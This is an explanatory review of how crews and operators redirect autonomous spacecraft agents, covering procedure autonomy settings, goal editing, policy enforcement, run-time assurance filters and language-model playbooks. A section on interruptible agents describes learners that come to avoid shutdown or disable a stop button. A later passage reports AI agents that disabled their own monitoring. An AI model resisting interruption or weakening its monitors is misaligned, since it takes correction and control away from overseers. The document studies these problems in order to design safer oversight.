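Space station crews and controllers work from written procedures, so a more gradual approach is to automate those one step at a time. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost (2006), in *Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy*, proposed writing them in a form that either people or computers could carry out. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues (2008) developed the idea in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*. Their software gives each step one of three settings:

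- Manual: a person does the step and tells the software when it is done.
- Consent: the software asks for permission, then does the step.
- Automated: the software does the step as soon as its conditions hold.

The crew can choose a setting for a whole procedure, a step or a single instruction. For example, they might let the software read a dozen voltages by itself but require it to get approval before closing a power switch. An instruction without its own setting uses its step's setting, and a step without one uses the procedure's. Procedure writers can restrict these choices, for instance where flight rules require human approval.

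To allow this, the writers had to add information that the station's procedures lacked: which command or reading each instruction refers to, what must be true before a step begins, and how to tell that it worked. Operators had often learned these conditions in training rather than from the written procedures. Writing them down would help a crew even if every step stayed manual.

The main advantage is that engineers can certify the manual and automatic methods together before flight, because each procedure contains both. Changing a setting then doesn't create a new version to test, whereas the patch for Remote Agent would have.

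This design is less flexible than the oxygen controls of 1997 because the crew must make their choice before the procedure starts. If they refuse consent for a step, the software stops the procedure and exits. They can also cancel a step and leave the procedure, but the design does not provide for taking over one step in the middle and letting the software continue with the next.

In a small evaluation, the team encoded two real procedures for the station's power system, one for diagnosing a tripped switch and one for restoring normal operation afterwards. They then tripped a switch in a detailed simulation of the station and ran the diagnostic procedure twice, once with every step manual and once with some steps automated. They wanted to find out whether the procedures could include both methods and whether people could change the settings without rewriting the procedures. They were not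 testing how much time a crew saves or how many errors it avoids. The team also tried the approach with a supervisor directing a robot across a delay of five to ten seconds, close to the delay planners expect for the Moon.

A system that asks for consent also needs a rule for when nobody answers. With the flying robot that Dorais and Nicewarner describe, the user could choose, for each kind of decision, to forbid the action, let the robot act with or without telling her, or have it ask first. If it asked and she did not reply in time, it took her silence as a yes or a no, depending on what she had chosen beforehand. "No" is the safer default for an action the crew cannot undo, such as venting a tank, but "yes" is better when waiting would do more harm, such as when a pump is overheating and everyone is asleep.

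## How can an agent's goals and rules be changed while it runs?

If the crew want an agent to behave differently for the rest of the day, they have to change its goals or the rules it follows, because taking over a valve or one step of a procedure changes neither. They also have to make sure that no part of the agent keeps working from the old instructions. They can edit the goals that a planner works from, give the agent guidance about how to choose, or have separate software enforce rules on it.

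A hypothetical case shows how these methods differ. Dust is rising at a Mars base, and the crew want the rovers to stay within 500 metres so that someone can walk to any rover that stops. But they have promised scientists on Earth a sample from a site 650 metres away. At 100 metres an hour, a rover would take three hours to drive from the limit to the site and back, plus half an hour to collect the sample. The crew decide that the weather will hold that long, so they want to keep the limit but allow this one trip beyond it. Nobody has run this case on any of the systems below, so the steps described for each are what its published design implies.

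### Editing the goals of a running planner

Remote Agent, which flew on Deep Space 1 in 1999, took goals as input from the start, but its prototype ran without any human control. In *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, Pell, Sawyer and colleagues describe what the team added so that controllers could correct the agent during a long mission.

On a conventional probe, controllers write the command sequence, so they know what the craft will be doing when a change arrives. Remote Agent chose its own activities, and its plan left some of the timing open, so even controllers with a copy of the plan could not work out its exact state at a given moment. A new value might arrive in the middle of a manoeuvre that relied on the old one.

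The team dealt with this through a shared store of goals called the mission profile, which could cover the whole mission. Each goal had a time, either fixed or relative to another goal, often with some slack. The planner worked on one period at a time, a few hours long during an encounter and several days long while coasting. A program called the mission manager gave it only the goals for the next period. To add a goal, controllers would:

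1. write it in the planner's own language, with details such as the target and the earliest start time;
2. check it against a copy of the mission profile on the ground;
3. send it as a file, followed by a short message telling the mission manager to read the file;
4. let it wait in the profile until the planner next needed goals.

Because the edit has to wait, it cannot disturb a plan that is already running. This keeps the agent consistent but makes the method slow. For an urgent change, controllers would send another command that abandons the current plan, puts the spacecraft into standby and makes it plan again. An edit that arrives just after the planner has received its goals for the next period does not take effect in that period either. Pell and colleagues left it to controllers to force a new plan when this delay mattered.

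A goal that passes the check on the ground may still not fit into the plan, since controllers don't know the spacecraft's exact condition. If the planner cannot achieve every goal, it drops or defers the lowest-priority ones and sends the ground a request for guidance.

Controllers could also correct the agent's information about its equipment. One message changed its diagnosis of a device, and another marked a device as unusable whatever its health. The second message let them save a failing data recorder for an important observation by making it unavailable for routine work until then. If they wrongly declared a broken device healthy, the agent would try it, diagnose the fault again and lose some time. Pell and colleagues expected nothing worse, which is reasonable for a recorder on a probe but not for an oxygen valve, because trying a broken valve could do harm.

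Numerical settings needed more care. If controllers lowered the spacecraft's maximum turning rate during a plan, a turn could overrun the time allotted to it and the whole plan could fail. The right method depended on whether the agent's plans relied on the number and on when it had to change:

| When to change it | The agent's plans rely on the value | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Add the change as a goal and force a new plan | Send the value straight to the program that uses it |
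| Later | Add the change as a goal for the planner to schedule | Send a file of messages for the plan to open at the right time |

If a plan fails, the planner schedules its goals again, but a change sent as a file of messages is lost once its latest start time has passed.

The agent's models of how the spacecraft worked were the hardest part to change. Controllers could update only some of them without a full software upgrade. Deep Space 1 carried a subset of the design, so its flight tested only part of it. During that flight, operators gave the agent new goals for a second run.

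Suppose the rover's planner has a timeline for how far the rover may go from base. The crew enter a limit of 500 metres from now until further notice, but this conflicts with the sample goal, which needs 650 metres. If the crew ignored the conflict, the planner would defer or drop whichever entry had the lower priority, so the crew might lose either the sample or the limit. Instead, they split the limit into three periods: 500 metres until 10:00, 650 metres from 10:00 to 13:30, and 500 metres after that. If the rover is already driving somewhere else beyond the limit, the crew must also force a new plan, which stops the rover where it is until the plan is ready.

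This works only if the planner already has a timeline for distance. Otherwise, the crew would have to find and delete every goal that was too far away, and do this again whenever Earth sent new goals.

### Revising a plan with the planner

Someone who edits goals alone learns of a conflict only when a check fails or the planning software rejects the edit. Schreckenghost and colleagues proposed that the crew and the planning software build plans together. In each round, the crew adds or changes a constraint, and the software rebuilds the plan and shows what changed.

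The proposed planner would let crews postpone a goal, change a value in a constraint, move a task within its permitted window, choose the order of parallel tasks, decide who does a job, and correct the planner's figures for supplies. These edits would apply only to one unusual situation and would not change the planner's permanent knowledge, because a mistake there could also spoil later plans. If the planner found no complete plan, it would show which goals it could not meet and which activities it had rejected, with the reasons.

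The crew could then compare alternatives by power and water use, hours of work for people and robots, and how many of the crew's preferences each plan satisfied. For the rover, they might ask for one plan that collects the sample today and another that waits for clear weather. The first puts the rover outside the limit for three and a half hours and uses power it may need if dust covers its solar panels. The second delivers the sample late and takes up half a day that the crew had meant for something else. The planner can add up the hours and the power, but the crew have to judge how much a late sample matters.

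A Mars crew would need to revise plans quickly. Replanning on a space shuttle mission took ground staff eight hours a day, which would be a full-time job for one member of a crew of four. But in 2000 the project to build the joint planning software had only just begun, and most automated planners could handle only one plan at a time. The 1997 chamber test had shown that a plan could include work for both people and machines, but it had not tested whether a crew could revise a plan this way.

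### Guidance on when to ask and what to prefer

Editing a plan deals with the work that is already in it. A standing instruction also covers tasks that come up later. Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, designed a framework in which a supervisor gives agents such instructions while they run. Unless told otherwise, an agent decides for itself. The supervisor can then add guidance of several kinds:

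- A permission requirement makes the agent ask before it takes a certain kind of action. One of their examples is "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3."
- A consultation requirement passes a particular choice to the supervisor, such as where to put a base.
- A strategy preference tells the agent which methods to favour, such as telephoning local organisations before sending a vehicle.

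They also wanted rules for groups, such as keeping two trucks within 15 miles of headquarters. This rule is similar to the rover's but harder, because the trucks would have to agree on which two stay. Their prototype did not support it.

Each rule has a condition and a response. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, define a strategy preference as a pair:

rule = ⟨κ, α⟩, with κ = ⟨Φ, Δ, A⟩ and α = ⟨F⁺, F⁻, R, φ⟩

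The condition κ describes the agent's situation: what it believes (Φ), what goals it has (Δ) and what it is already doing (A). The response α describes the plans it should choose from, by the features they must have (F⁺), the features they must not have (F⁻), the roles that people, places and things fill in them (R), and any limits on those roles (φ). The rover's limit would look like this:

- Condition: the rover believes that dust is rising, and it is choosing how to respond to a task.
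- Response: a plan whose farthest point is no more than 500 metres from base.

A second rule tells the rover to adopt any sampling task that the crew have promised to somebody. At the 650-metre site the rules disagree. In the original version of the framework, guidance worked as a filter that removed every plan that broke a rule, so contradictory rules could leave the agent with no plan at all. The 2002 version gives each rule a weight and scores the plans:

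score(p) = (sum of the weights of the rules p satisfies) − (sum of the weights of the rules p breaks)

Suppose the crew give the limit a weight of 5 and the promise a weight of 8:

| Plan | Limit (5) | Promise (8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the sample now | Broken | Kept | 3 |
| Postpone it until the dust settles | Kept | Kept | 13 |
| Drop it | Kept | Broken | −3 |

The rover postpones collecting the sample, which isn't what the crew wanted. The promise rule required it to adopt the task, and in the prototype's plan library, a plan that queues a task also counts as adopting it. To get the sample today, the crew have to add "delay" to the features that the promise rule prohibits. Postponing then breaks that rule and scores −3, so the rover collects the sample instead.

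Because weights add up, two minor preferences worth 3 each could together outweigh a safety limit worth 5, and whoever added the second preference might not realise it. A limit that must hold therefore needs some protection other than its weight.

The crew can avoid the arithmetic by requiring the rover to ask permission before it goes beyond 500 metres while dust is rising. They then approve the trip for the promised sample and refuse all others. After a refusal, the rover tries its next-best plan. Myers and Morley point out that rules about when to ask cannot conflict with each other in this way. But each request interrupts the crew, so this method suits a single sample better than frequent trips beyond 500 metres.

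If the rover is busy when the sampling task arrives, it will have no plan available for starting the task at once, even if the rules favour it. In the 2002 version, the agent can build a new plan that first pauses or ends its current job. It considers this only if the new task has at least as high a priority, the old one is not nearly finished, and a current rule recommends the change. Someone also has to write the steps for leaving the old job tidily. For example, a truck carrying supplies should drop them at a depot, and a rover should stow its arm before it drives off.

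Guidance affects an agent only while it is choosing a plan. If a rover is already 600 metres out when the crew add the limit, it has already chosen its plan, and the rule alone would not bring it back. The prototype also recognised only direct conflicts, so it could not detect in advance that two acceptable plans would fail together, for instance because both needed the same battery charge.

Myers and Morley tried the framework on simulated trucks and helicopters responding to a hurricane in Central America. They showed that software could apply such rules and settle the simpler conflicts, but did not measure whether supervisors wrote good rules or got better results with them.

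### Policies enforced from outside the agent

The agent has to apply that guidance itself, so a badly written agent could ignore it. KAoS, a system developed with funding from NASA and the US military research agency DARPA, keeps the rules outside the agent. Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues explain in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS* that its policies bind an agent even if it doesn't consent to them or know they exist.

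A KAoS policy can permit, forbid or require an action, or waive a requirement. Each policy specifies the kind of action, who performs it and in what circumstances, and has a priority number. People choose the terms from menus, and the software translates them into a formal language with a shared vocabulary of actions, actors and places.

When somebody adds a policy, KAoS sorts all the policies by priority and compares each with those below it. Two policies conflict if they are of opposing types and some action could fall under both. The system recognises three kinds of conflict: an action can be both permitted and forbidden, both required and not required, or both required and forbidden. It finds these conflicts even if one policy covers rovers in general and the other covers a single rover, because its vocabulary records that the single rover belongs to the general class.

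The rover case is a clash between a requirement and a prohibition. Suppose the crew write these two policies:

- Limit, priority 1: no rover may drive to a place more than 500 metres from base.
- Promise, priority 2: Rover 2 must drive to the sample site.

The promise has the higher priority, so it stays as it is, and KAoS rewrites the limit as little as it can. If W is the set of rovers that a policy covers and D the set of destinations, what remains of the limit is:

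(W_limit \ W_promise) × D_limit, together with (W_limit ∩ W_promise) × (D_limit \ D_promise)

The sign \ means "except", ∩ means "in both", and × pairs each rover with each destination. The first part forbids every rover except Rover 2 from going beyond 500 metres. The second part forbids Rover 2 from going beyond 500 metres except to the sample site. KAoS shows the person the result for approval before the new policies take effect. It also keeps a link to the original limit, so it can restore that limit if the crew later delete the promise.

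If the priorities were reversed, KAoS would rewrite the promise instead. This would remove the promise entirely, because the only place it sends Rover 2 is forbidden. If the priorities do not resolve the conflict, the system prompts a person to choose.

KAoS detects this conflict only because both policies are about driving. If the crew had written that Rover 2 must "collect the sample", KAoS would have found no overlap with a rule about driving unless its vocabulary recorded that collecting this sample involves a drive of 650 metres. Without that record, Rover 2 would have set out under an obligation that it was not allowed to meet.

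The final policies go to programs called guards, which switch on the right enforcers. An enforcer for the limit would sit between the rover's planner and its motors and block any drive command that broke the rule. The most dependable enforcers are part of the operating system or a similar layer that every program has to go through. Others need small changes to the agent's code, and KAoS typically gives very few permissions to agents without those changes.

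Obligations are harder to enforce, because software can block an action but can't easily make an agent perform one. Enforcers usually monitor whether the agent meets its obligation, and may reduce its permissions if it doesn't. Sometimes they can meet the obligation themselves. If an agent must report every five minutes, an enforcer can read its status and send the report. An enforcer of that kind can't collect a rock, so KAoS can keep Rover 2 within the limit much more reliably than it can ensure that the sample is collected.

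A badly worded prohibition can also do damage. If an enforcer checks each short stage of a drive separately, it would stop Rover 2 at 500 metres despite the exception for the sample site, because the next stage does not end there. Worse, it could strand a rover that was 600 metres out when the limit took effect, since the first stage home might end at 580 metres, still beyond the limit. The crew should instead forbid rovers that are beyond 500 metres from moving farther away, and the exception should cover the whole route and expire after one trip.

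The planner must also include the limit, or it may generate one forbidden route after another and drain the battery. With the limit included, the enforcer only has to block a route when the planner makes an error.

### Adjusting permissions automatically

A crew may be too busy to revise a policy that no longer suits the situation. Bradshaw's group later extended KAoS with Kaa (short for "KAoS adjustable autonomy"), which can change permissions and obligations by itself. It uses a probabilistic model to estimate the value of each possible adjustment and makes a change if that looks better than leaving things alone. If the only sheltered ground were 520 metres from base, for example, Kaa might let a rover cross the limit to reach it before the dust arrived.

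This would help if the crew were asleep, but it would weaken the main advantage of an explicit limit, that people know where the rover won't go. The quality of Kaa's choice would also depend on how accurately it estimated the dust and the rover's value. A crew would probably want to prevent Kaa from changing some policies and to be told whenever it changed any of the others.

### Policies for crews on other planets

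Van Diggelen, Bradshaw and others applied KAoS to crewed planetary missions as part of a project to design a software assistant for astronauts. In one prototype, a team of people and machines had to bring a hypothermic astronaut back to the habitat. The researchers wrote fifteen policies on matters such as who must tell whom when a job is done. They created eight different teams by switching some of these policies on or off, which changed who took the lead, how the team coordinated its plans and how it divided the tasks. All eight rescued the astronaut, some by relying heavily on a central authority and others by leaving more to each member.

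In *Assessing Human-Agent Teams for Future Space Missions* (2010), Smets, van Diggelen and colleagues then connected KAoS to Brahms, a program that simulates how people work together. A simulated agent can check with KAoS whether an action is allowed before deciding what to do. The researchers required that agents be able to disobey. That suits a simulation in which some agents represent astronauts, who sometimes break rules, but a real rover near a cliff needs an enforcer that blocks forbidden commands.

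The simulation can run in real time, so people can join in, and the researchers can stage events such as an astronaut fainting. This is an inexpensive way to find a bad policy before a mission. Good results in the simulation are little evidence that the policies would work on Mars, because the simulated team members do only what their programmers thought of.

KAoS has had some use outside simulations. In one exercise, two people and five robots worked in mixed teams to find and catch an intruder on a Navy pier.

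### Speed, predictability and missing words

| | Editing goals | Guidance | Outside policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a change takes effect | At the next planning period, or sooner if the crew halt the current plan | The next time the agent chooses a plan | When the enforcers receive it |
| What the crew can predict | Most of the agent's actions, if they read the plan first | The choice between known plans, though less easily as weighted rules pile up | What the agent will not do, but not what it will do instead |
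| What it can miss | Anything the planner's model leaves out | Tasks already under way, and plans that interfere with each other | Conflicts between actions that the vocabulary does not connect |
| Where people tried it | Partly in flight, on Deep Space 1 | On simulated vehicles | Mostly among software agents, with some use on robots |

The computing time for checking a policy is unlikely to be a problem. In limited tests on an ordinary computer of the early 2000s, Bradshaw and colleagues found that KAoS resolved conflicts in a fraction of a second, although storing each new policy typically took about ten times as long. A crew would take much longer than either step to write the policy correctly.

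The methods work best together. The crew could add collecting the sample to the planner's goals, have an enforcer apply the 500-metre limit, and make the rover ask before it uses the exception. The limit would then still apply if the plan contained a mistake, because it does not depend on the planner.

All of them, however, rely on predefined terms. Suppose a crew member notices that a rover's wheels slip on a pale gravel that nobody has seen before. If the software has no term for the gravel, she can't forbid the rover to cross it. She could mark an area of the map as forbidden, but that would close some safe ground and miss any patches she hasn't found. KAoS accepts new terms while it runs, but its enforcer would still need a way to recognise the gravel in a camera image.

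Remote Agent let controllers get around this problem by sending a file of low-level commands for an action missing from the planner's model, such as a fast turn to shake loose a stuck solar panel. The planner did not take the file's contents into account, so controllers had to check for themselves that the commands would not clash with anything else the spacecraft was doing.

A correctly worded rule can also fail to serve its purpose. The crew chose a limit of 500 metres because somebody could walk that far to rescue a rover. A rover 450 metres away behind a steep ridge is within the limit, though nobody could reach it in a dust storm. The rule also forbids driving 520 metres away on open ground, where a rescue would still be possible. The crew could add a rule about ridges, but they would have to think of the problem first.

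## How can a learned or language-model agent be redirected in flight?

A crew can find and edit a written goal or policy, but agents that learn their behaviour from practice or from large amounts of text have nothing equivalent inside them. Engineers are testing two kinds of learned agent for spacecraft: small neural networks that fire thrusters, and large language models that plan work or help with faults. People redirect both mainly from outside, by changing the information they receive and limiting what their commands can do.

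### Why a trained network has no goal to edit

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, trained small networks to steer a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft around another one and inspect it from all sides. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and a training program adjusts it to earn a higher numerical reward. Their reward was:

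r = 0.1 × (points inspected) − 0.1 × (fuel used)

This formula contains both goals, to see as much as possible and to save fuel, but only the training program uses it, and that program stays on the ground. The network that would fly turns up to 11 numbers, such as the craft's position, its speed and the angle of the Sun, into thrusts in three directions, using about 70,000 stored numbers called weights. Training for the two goals shaped all the weights together, so no single weight represents the goal of saving fuel. An operator who wants to save fuel after launch can't raise the second 0.1 to 0.2, because the formula isn't aboard, and changing weights by hand would have effects that nobody could predict.

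Knowing a network's reward is not enough to predict its behaviour. Dunlap and colleagues trained ten networks with the same reward and the same six inputs. One circled its target steadily and used an average of 74 metres per second of fuel (engineers often measure fuel by the change of speed it provides). Another followed a more complicated path and used half as much. An operator choosing between them would need their test results as well as the goals they were trained for.

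The crew could in principle retrain a network during the mission. But new weights change a robot's future behaviour, so they need a separate evaluation before use, as Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*. Retraining is therefore a redesign, like the patch that managers refused for Remote Agent, and is too slow for most problems in flight.

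### Choosing among controllers trained in advance

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's three-year STARS programme looked for quicker ways to direct such networks. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025), the team first hoped to let an operator change the relative importance of the goals during flight. They trained a network under many different weightings of the reward so that it could follow whichever one the operator picked. In simulation, its behaviour matched the operator's choice, and it used much less fuel than ordinary networks while still inspecting well. But the team judged the method too immature to include in the operators' interface.

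The prototype they built instead lets the operator choose among networks trained before the mission, such as one that saves fuel and one that works faster. The design shows the path the craft would probably take under each, and she can pick one or enter her own plan. If the network she picks performs badly, she can override it with scripted commands.

Switching networks takes effect at once, and engineers can test each network before launch. But the operator can only choose priorities that somebody thought of in advance. Hobbs and colleagues say that once she has chosen, she has few ways to direct particular actions. For example, if the fuel-saving network keeps passing too quickly over a damaged panel, she can't tell it to linger there.

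Much of the steering therefore happens before launch, when engineers decide which networks to train. Astronauts seem to want a part in that. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 25 people, most of whom had been astronauts or had taken part in simulated missions. All of them wanted to help develop and train the AI systems they would use. None favoured fully autonomous decisions, and as a group they considered an always-available override essential. The sample was small and voluntary, and the survey shows what crews would accept, not what would keep them safest.

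The STARS team found that operators could adjust far more in another part of the system, the run-time assurance layer. There the operator can change the value of a safety limit, rank the limits by importance, or turn one off. These changes took effect in real time when the team connected the interface to its laboratory, which uses small drones to imitate satellites. Experienced spacecraft operators had not yet tried the interface in a study, so nobody knew how well they would use these settings.

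### A filter between the controller and the thrusters

Run-time assurance works like a filter. It sits between the controller and the equipment and checks every command. To do this it needs the present state of the spacecraft, a model of how the spacecraft moves, and a definition of the safe set, which is the collection of states that engineers consider safe. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The controller proposes a command, u.
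2. The filter predicts the state that u would lead to.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the filter passes u on unchanged.
4. If it isn't, the filter sends a different command.

In the simplest design, the different command comes from a backup controller that engineers have already verified, such as one that always brakes. A less intrusive design sends the safe command closest to the one the controller wanted:

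u_sent = the command u′ with the smallest |u′ − u| that keeps the next state in the safe set

The STARS team mostly used the closest safe command, because it lets the spacecraft continue its task, and kept the backup for limits that do not suit that method, such as total fuel use. The filter handled 14 limits at once, including ones for distance, temperature, battery charge and keeping sensors pointed away from the Sun. In most configurations, each check took less than two milliseconds on the kind of processors that could fly in space.

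The safe set must exclude states from which no command could avert an accident, so engineers define it by speed as well as distance. A craft one metre from its target and closing at one metre per second hasn't touched it yet, but would need six metres to stop with the thrusters in Dunlap and colleagues' simulation.

The filter doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it can check a person's commands too. In a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person steered a platform with a joystick while the filter kept the platform's sensor from pointing in forbidden directions. The main benefit for an operator is that the filter's limits are named numbers, so she can find the speed limit and change it. She can't do that with anything inside the network.

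### Tightening a speed limit during docking

A spacecraft approaching a docking port in a straight line shows what such a change does. Let d be its distance from the port in metres and v its closing speed in metres per second. The speed limit falls as the craft gets closer:

v ≤ v₀ + kd

Here v₀ is the highest speed allowed at contact, and k is how much the speed limit rises with each metre of distance. Dunlap and colleagues used a limit of this form for their inspection craft, with v₀ = 0.2 and k close to 0.002. Their thrusters could produce one newton of force, enough to accelerate a 12-kilogram craft by about 0.083 metres per second each second.

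If the filter checks once a second, the craft will be v metres closer at the next check. An acceleration of a towards the port will have added a to its speed. Ignoring the few centimetres that the acceleration itself adds to the distance travelled, the command is safe if:

v + a ≤ v₀ + k(d − v)

Moving v to the other side gives the largest acceleration the filter can allow:

a ≤ v₀ + k(d − v) − v

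At 100 metres and 0.38 metres per second, that comes to about 0.019. If the network commands full thrust, 0.083, the filter reduces it to 0.019, which takes 0.23 newtons instead of 1. A filter that switched to a braking backup would slow the craft to 0.30 metres per second, which is also safe but wastes fuel and time. With the first filter, the craft follows the limit down, braking very slightly, and docks at 0.2 metres per second just under six minutes later.

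Now the operator sees that the port's lights have failed and halves both numbers:

| Distance | Original limit (m/s) | Tightened limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50 m | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10 m | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Contact | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Time for the last 100 m at the limit | 5 min 47 s | 11 min 33 s |

If the craft is at 100 metres and moving at 0.40 metres per second, her change immediately puts it outside the safe set. No command can bring it back within a second, because the thrusters can cut its speed by only 0.083 metres per second in that time. A filter that only searches for safe commands would find none, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do in this case. Full braking would bring the craft under the new limit in 2.4 seconds and less than a metre. Some filters slow the craft more gently, by requiring the excess speed to shrink at a set rate.

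The network does not change, so it may keep commanding more thrust all the way to the port, and the filter will cut back each command. The approach takes about twice as long, as the operator presumably intended.

She can also tighten the limit too late. Slowing from 0.2 to 0.1 metres per second takes 18 centimetres, so if she lowers the limit within 18 centimetres of contact, the vehicle will not finish slowing in time. A heavy cargo ship with a hundredth of the acceleration would need 18 metres. A good interface would warn her when a new limit cannot take effect in time. For an approach at Mars, an operator on Earth could set the limit beforehand but could not adjust it during the approach, because the six minutes would pass before her signal arrived. Wang and colleagues also recommend that fast physical feedback stay aboard.

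She can also tighten the limit too far. If she sets v₀ to zero, thinking that the slowest contact is the safest, the permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the distance, so the craft never docks even though every command is safe. With k at 0.002, it would still be about seven centimetres away after an hour.

In Dunlap and colleagues' experiments, the filter enforced speed limits on an inspection network that had been trained without them. The craft circled slightly closer to its target and missed some inspection points, but it used less fuel (10 metres per second less delta-v). The lost coverage may be acceptable, but an operator would want to know about it before changing the limit.

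The filter also depends on accurate measurements. In another run, the researchers used a controller that steered the craft straight at its target. With perfect simulated data, the filter kept the craft 10 metres away. When they fed the filter noisy measurements from a flying drone, the craft came slightly closer. Each simulated spacecraft had a radius of five metres, so they would touch at 10 metres, and a real mission would need a margin.

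### Learning from being stopped

If an agent is still learning during the mission, stopping it can affect how it behaves afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owners only meant to keep it dry.

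The same process could teach a rover to avoid the area around a habitat because crew members often stop it there while walking past. In the worst case, an agent could learn to disable its stop button. It could also learn to seek interruptions, for instance if being carried home saved it a long drive.

Orseau and Armstrong found that the outcome depends on the learning rule. They assume that an interruption works by forcing the agent's next action, so that in its own record the agent appears to have chosen to stop. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both value an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows:

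Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here r is the reward and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When somebody stops the robot in the rain, Q-learning still values the trip as if the robot would carry the box, so the value stays at about 1. Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate, and the value falls towards 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again, whereas Sarsa in general does not. Sarsa can be corrected with a small change, which is to update its estimate during an interruption with the action its own policy would have chosen.

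The conditions of the proof are hard to meet on a spacecraft. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other and must keep trying every action indefinitely, but no crew would let it try venting their air even once. A crew also needs a stop button that works every time, but the proof requires the button to fail sometimes, less and less often over time, because an agent that people always stop at the same place never learns what comes after it.

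The practical answer is to finish training on the ground and fix the weights before launch, as the STARS team did with its inspection networks. A network with fixed weights cannot learn from interruptions in flight, but it may already have learned to rely on them in training. Hobbs and colleagues report that networks trained with the run-time assurance filter switched on relied on it in risky situations, unless the reward penalized each intervention. If an operator later turned off one of the filter's limits, a network that relied on the filter might fly into the danger that limit had prevented.

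Two gaps in the theory matter for a crew. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether their result could extend to methods that adjust a controller's behaviour directly, such as the one Dunlap and colleagues used. They also left open the case of scheduled interruptions, which a robot should take into account. If the crew shut down a robot every night at two, for example, they would want it to put down its load first.

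### Instructions and stored rules for language models

A language model is also a trained network, but an operator can redirect it with written instructions because it takes text as input. This removes much of the difficulty of referring to things that have no predefined term. If a rover slips on an unfamiliar pale gravel, for example, a crew member could send a description and photograph of the gravel to a model that also reads images, and tell it to plan routes around anything similar.

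But the model has to interpret what she wrote. It might take "pale" to include harmless dust, or apply the instruction only to today's drive. An instruction in one conversation may also be missing from the next, so a lasting rule has to be stored as text that other software gives the model whenever the rule is relevant.

*GUIDE* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested such a store in a simulator based on the spaceflight game *Kerbal Space Program*. A language model piloted a spacecraft that had to get close to a target while avoiding a third craft that guarded it. The model's weights never changed. Its store, called a playbook, was a list of rules in ordinary language, many with a condition attached, such as the guard coming within a certain distance. Before each decision, software gave the model the rules whose conditions were met.

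The playbook began empty. Between batches of flights, a more powerful model reviewed records, mostly of flights that had gone badly, and added, changed or deleted rules. In every scenario, its first revision addressed the pilot's mistake of continuing to chase the target while the guard closed in. The new rules required the pilot to break off and thrust sideways, then resume the approach.

The language-model pilot did better with its best playbook than with none in all four scenarios. In three of them the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but in the fourth a difference that large could fairly easily have been luck (p = 0.14). A simple scripted controller also scored about five times better in that fourth scenario than the language model with its best playbook. All four gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Carrasco and colleagues reported the best of several playbooks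 for each scenario.

The rules did not steadily improve with more experience. The last playbook was not the best one in any of the four scenarios, and some later versions did far worse than earlier ones. A rule that a crew adds in a hurry could also make performance worse, even if it looks sensible, so it would be safer to try it in a simulator first and keep the old version.

This experiment is indirect evidence about redirecting an agent in flight. Another model wrote the rules, and it did so between flights, partly because careful reasoning takes too long while the craft is moving. But the experiment shows that a few sentences can change how a fixed model flies. A crew member could read those sentences and delete one she disagreed with, which she could not do with 70,000 weights.

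### Limits on tools and permissions

Instructions can also have unintended effects. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Adding an instruction to leave the monitoring alone would help, but an agent could misread that too. On a spacecraft, the most important limits should be in separate software that the agent cannot change.

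A language model can affect a spacecraft only through tools, which are programs it can call to read a sensor, send out a robot or switch a pump. If the crew withdraw a tool, the model can't use it, however it interprets its instructions. Withdrawing a tool takes the same approach as an outside policy, and it works only if no remaining tool can produce the same effect. For example, an agent that can't switch the pump directly can still control it if it can edit the pump's schedule.

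Lopez-Francos and colleagues built such limits into their anomaly-triage design. The language model can request information-gathering actions from a fixed list. It can propose actions that alter the vehicle but cannot execute them. If the crew approve one, ordinary software carries it out by following a written procedure.

The model's requests have a fixed form. A request to send a robot must specify the target, the measurements wanted, the conditions for stopping and a time limit. The model does not steer the robot. Other programs keep the official record of the fault and estimate how likely each explanation is. The record distinguishes between measurements that found no ammonia, measurements that failed and measurements that nobody has made. A model working from a long conversation might confuse the three, and that mistake could kill someone on a ship with a possible leak.

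In their main scenario, which they adapted from the false ammonia alarm of 2015, the software considers a real leak, a faulty reading and some other cooling problem:

1. The crew move to safety, and the model asks whether they noticed irritation, haze or droplets. They did not. This makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the module stays isolated.
2. The next step is a measurement near the suspect heat exchanger. The checking software will not let a crew member go in for it, so the model requests a robot.
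3. The robot finds no ammonia, and a faulty reading becomes the leading explanation.
4. The model proposes restarting the computer that relayed the reading. The crew approve, and the false reading clears.
5. The module stays closed until a separate measurement of the cabin air shows that it is safe, because the robot tested only one spot.

The crew can redirect the investigation at each step without changing the model. They could report a smell that changes the ranking, decline the robot inspection, or leave the computer alone until they have another reading. Their answers go into the record, so they inform the next proposal.

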